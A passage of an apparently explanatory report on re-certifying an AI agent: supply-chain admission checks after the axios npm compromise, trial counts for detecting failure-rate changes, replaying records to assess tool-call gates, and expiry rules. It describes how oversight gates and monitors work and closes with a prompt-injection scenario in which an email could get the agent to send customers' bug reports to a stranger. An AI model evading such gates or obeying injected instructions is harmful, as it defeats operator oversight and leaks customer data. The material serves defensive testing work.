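The compromise of the npm package axios in March 2026 lasted about three hours. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes a maintainer's account of the incident. The attackers spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer, posing as a company founder with a convincing Slack workspace. During a video meeting, the maintainer installed malware disguised as a missing update, which gave the attackers control of the computer. They published the first malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15. People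 reported the problem on the project's page, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete their reports.

A monthly check of the registry would almost certainly have found a safe version before the attack and another after it. A check of the agent's own computer might have found the malware later, but by then the attackers could already have copied its passwords.

The company therefore needs admission checks, which run before a new component enters the agent. The malicious axios release added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, which had appeared on npm about 18 hours earlier. Even if nobody had recognised the malware, a lockfile would have kept the old version of axios in place, and a three-day cooldown would have rejected the new one.

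### How many trials does a comparison need?

Re-certification also has to detect changes in behaviour that no admission check can see, such as a model that has become slightly easier to deceive. Small differences need surprisingly large tests. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for comparing versions of an agent, gives a formula for the number of trials. In its more common two-sided form, which looks for a change in either direction, each version needs

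n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 1% to 2%, n is about 2,300 trials per version. *AgentAssay* itself uses a one-sided test, which looks only for a decline in performance and needs about 1,820.

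By the two-sided formula, a test with 300 trials per version would reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the new rate were nearly 5% or more. The company could combine monthly tests of 300 trials, but collecting 2,300 would take almost eight months, and the agent would keep changing in the meantime.

Random variation between whole benchmark runs causes a similar problem. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the same agent's score typically varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Researchers would need about 9 complete runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement, though a ten-point improvement might show up in a single run.

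The company needs fewer trials if it only wants to show that the failure rate is below a fixed limit. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding when an AI system may operate, Srivastava (2026) lists how many trials without a failure are needed for 95% confidence: 29 to show that the rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Srivastava requires the tester to choose the limit first. In the paper's invented example, a company wants to show that a server blocks at least 90% of refunds above an agent's limit. The server blocks all 25 attempts in the first test, but the failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, so the claim remains unresolved. After the server blocks all 60 attempts in a later test, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6.0%, which is below the 10% the company needs.

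### Reusing old runs

Records of earlier runs can reduce the number of new trials needed. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use these records to assess a planned change before making it. The main example is a coding agent whose tool calls pass through a gate. A second model gives each call a risk score, and the gate runs the call, stops the agent, or refuses the call and lets the agent try something else. The existing records come from a gate that ran every call.

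To predict the effect of a stricter gate, the researchers replay each recorded run and look for the first call that the new gate would have blocked. What happens next depends on the run:

1. If the new gate would have allowed every call, the recorded result still applies.
2. If it would have stopped the agent, any harm before that point still counts and later harm does not. The company must decide in advance how to count the unfinished task.
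3. If it would have refused a call and let the agent continue, the records can't show what the agent would have done next. The researchers restore the sandbox to its state just before the refusal and run only the rest of the task again.

For example, suppose a run has four calls with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the new gate blocks anything above 0.94. The first two calls are the same under both gates. The new gate would stop the agent at the third call, which is too late to prevent harm at the second but early enough to prevent harm at the fourth. The records therefore need to show when the harm happened. In one test, leaving out the timing raised the lowest harm limit that the researchers could certify from 6.4% to 15.9%.

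The main experiment used 7,200 recorded runs to assess two gates that let the agent try again. A gate would pass if its harm rate was at most 25% and its task success rate was at least 37%, with 95% confidence in each limit.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a blocked call | 14% | 41% |
| Possible harm rate, from the records alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Estimated harm rate after partial reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
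| Harm rate in a live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The records alone were not enough to decide either case. With the partial reruns, gate 2 passed and gate 1 failed, as they did in the live test. The reruns used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. This comparison doesn't count the original 7,200 runs, so the method is most useful to an operator who already has good records.

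The method assumes that nothing else has changed. When the researchers replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 recorded runs, so the old records could not be used to predict its behavior. An unannounced change to a tool or a hosted model would also make the predictions unreliable. Telling the agent about the gate would too, since it led the agent to abandon more tasks than the replay had predicted. The experiments used two open-weight models from one family, and neither was trying to evade oversight.

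For the example company, the clearest use is a change to its own approval rules, such as requiring approval for a new type of email. Tool updates are harder. By the same reasoning, if a vendor changes only the code behind a tool, runs that never called the tool should still count. If the vendor changes the tool's description, the model receives different text from the start of every run, so any old run might go differently. Zhao and colleagues did not test either case.

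### Expiry dates, triggers and monitoring

An operator could try to avoid scheduled tests altogether by monitoring the live agent. Monitoring covers the agent's work with real customers and real tools, and it continues between tests. If it catches harmful changes sooner, the operator can also test less often.

But monitoring can show that something has changed without showing whether an old safety claim still holds. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that operators need to decide in advance which changes or warning signs invalidate a claim and what they will then retest. Monitoring can also miss the harm completely. A log of the agent's tool calls would not have shown the extra copies of emails that postmark-mcp sent from its own code. An agent that nobody has attacked this month will look safe whether or not it can resist an attack.

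Aviation is stricter. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, a standard for software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft systems. When such a tool changes, its earlier approval no longer counts unless the applicant shows the change doesn't affect the certification. The paper recommends the same default for AI, where most governance documents have no expiry conditions. Each document would list the events that end its validity, set a date on which it expires anyway, and name the person responsible for renewing it.

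*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar combination. Each profile is valid for a fixed period and has a machine-readable list of changes that end that period early. These changes include a new area of use, more consequential actions, new access, removal of an important control, and any change to the model or harness that could alter the tested behaviour.

If every change invalidated every test result, the company would never finish testing. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) therefore links each piece of evidence to the things it depends on, such as a tool, a model or a policy. The company can reuse the evidence only if it has recorded all of those dependencies and knows that none has changed.

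Srivastava's R-BED goes further by considering the size of the change and how much the evidence depends on the changed part:

| Size of the change | Evidence depends heavily on the part | Evidence depends on it to some extent | Evidence hardly depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person confirms that the evidence still holds | Keep the evidence | Keep the evidence |
| Minor | Repeat the test | A person confirms that the evidence still holds | Keep the evidence |
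| Major | Discard the evidence | Repeat the test | A person confirms that the evidence still holds |

The table works only if the company measures the size of each change sensibly. It should treat the issue tracker's update as a major change, whatever its version number. The effect of new wording is also easy to underestimate. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, rewritten descriptions alone made agents worse at their tasks. Many small changes can add up to a large one, but R-BED doesn't model this and leaves each organisation to set its own limit.

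R-BED also separates four activities that people often group together as continuous assurance:

- Calendar reviews establish whether the evidence and the permission to operate are still current.
- Monitoring detects when a measurement crosses a set limit.
- Scheduled challenges, such as forcing a failure on purpose, test whether safeguards and monitors still work.
- Reassessments after a change or incident establish whether particular evidence still holds.

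For its highest-priority risks, R-BED suggests daily monitoring, weekly human review, monthly tests of safeguards and a new authorisation at least every 90 days. For its lowest-priority risks, an authorisation can last up to 365 days. Srivastava calls these intervals illustrative defaults, and nobody has tested whether they prevent harm. AIUC-1, an existing certificate for agents, has a similar schedule. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it requires attack testing every quarter and a review of controls every year.

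R-BED is the most useful of these proposals for the example company because it doesn't use one activity as a substitute for the others. However, its exact intervals are no better supported by evidence than the "weeks" Srivastava and Sah suggest.

### A schedule for the example agent

Admission checks reduce the number of harmful changes left for later tests to detect. If they stop nine out of ten, harmful changes in the earlier example would get through once in 1,000 days instead of once in 100, and the best interval for a $5,000 evaluation would be 100 days. At about $2 a trial, $5,000 covers the 2,300 trials needed to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. A smaller test with 300 saved cases would cost $600, and its best interval would be about 35 days. Rounding these intervals down gives a small test every month and a large one every quarter.

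In the table below, a line is "measured" if data support it directly, "calculated" if it follows from a formula with invented costs, and "judged" if it is a reasonable choice that has not been tested directly.

| When | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **At every change** | | |
| A package, skill or local server has a new release | Checks hashes against the lockfile and waits three days, except for published security fixes | Judged, from nine malicious releases, of which six lasted less than a day |
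| A tool definition differs from the approved copy | Blocks the tool until an employee has reviewed any added power or new wording | Judged; the workload of about 18 reviews a month is calculated from measured update rates |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission, or loses an approval rule | Checks what all the tools can do together, then runs the relevant attacks | Judged |
| The model, its settings or the framework changes | Runs the large test with new attacks before the change goes live | Measured: one model gave harmful answers to between 2% and 72% of requests, depending on the framework |
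| Somebody publishes a relevant attack or flaw | Adds it to the saved cases and tests it | Judged |
| **After accumulated change** | | |
| 25 tool definitions have changed since the last test | Runs the 300 saved cases early | Judged; at average rates, this happens about once a month |
| **By calendar** | | |
| Every day | Sends harmless requests with known answers to the remote servers and the hosted model | Judged; nobody has measured the best interval |
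| Every 30 days | Runs the 300 saved cases and tries to send an email without approval | Calculated |
| Every 90 days | Runs 2,300 trials, including new attacks, and renews or withdraws permission to operate | Calculated |

New tools would add about 11 reviews a month, bringing the total to roughly 30, or one to two per working day. The scheduled tests would need about 11,600 trials a year, because each quarterly test can replace that month's small test. At $2 per trial, they would cost about $23,000 a year, not counting extra tests after a model change or the time needed to write new attacks.

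The calculated intervals are no more reliable than the invented costs they are based on. They were also calculated separately for each test, on the assumption that each one finds every harmful change. In practice, the small test would miss many small changes, and the large test would only need to find what the small one had missed. A company whose agent can make payments should assume more harm per day and test more often. A company whose agent only drafts text for employees to check could reasonably wait longer between tests.

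The company also needs to decide what happens when a test is late. Under R-BED, an expired authorisation no longer counts. The example company could then let the agent keep reading bug reports and drafting replies, but switch off every tool that can send data out. One named employee should be responsible for the renewal date, because the rest of the schedule depends on somebody noticing when it passes.

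Under this schedule, the agent's client would check for the tracker's update the next time it fetched the tool list, without waiting for the next monthly test. It would find a new argument that accepts a web address, block the tool and alert an employee. If nobody needs the argument, the employee can approve the tool with that argument disabled. Otherwise, before approving the tool, the company has to test whether an email to the support mailbox can get the agent to send customers' bug reports to a stranger.
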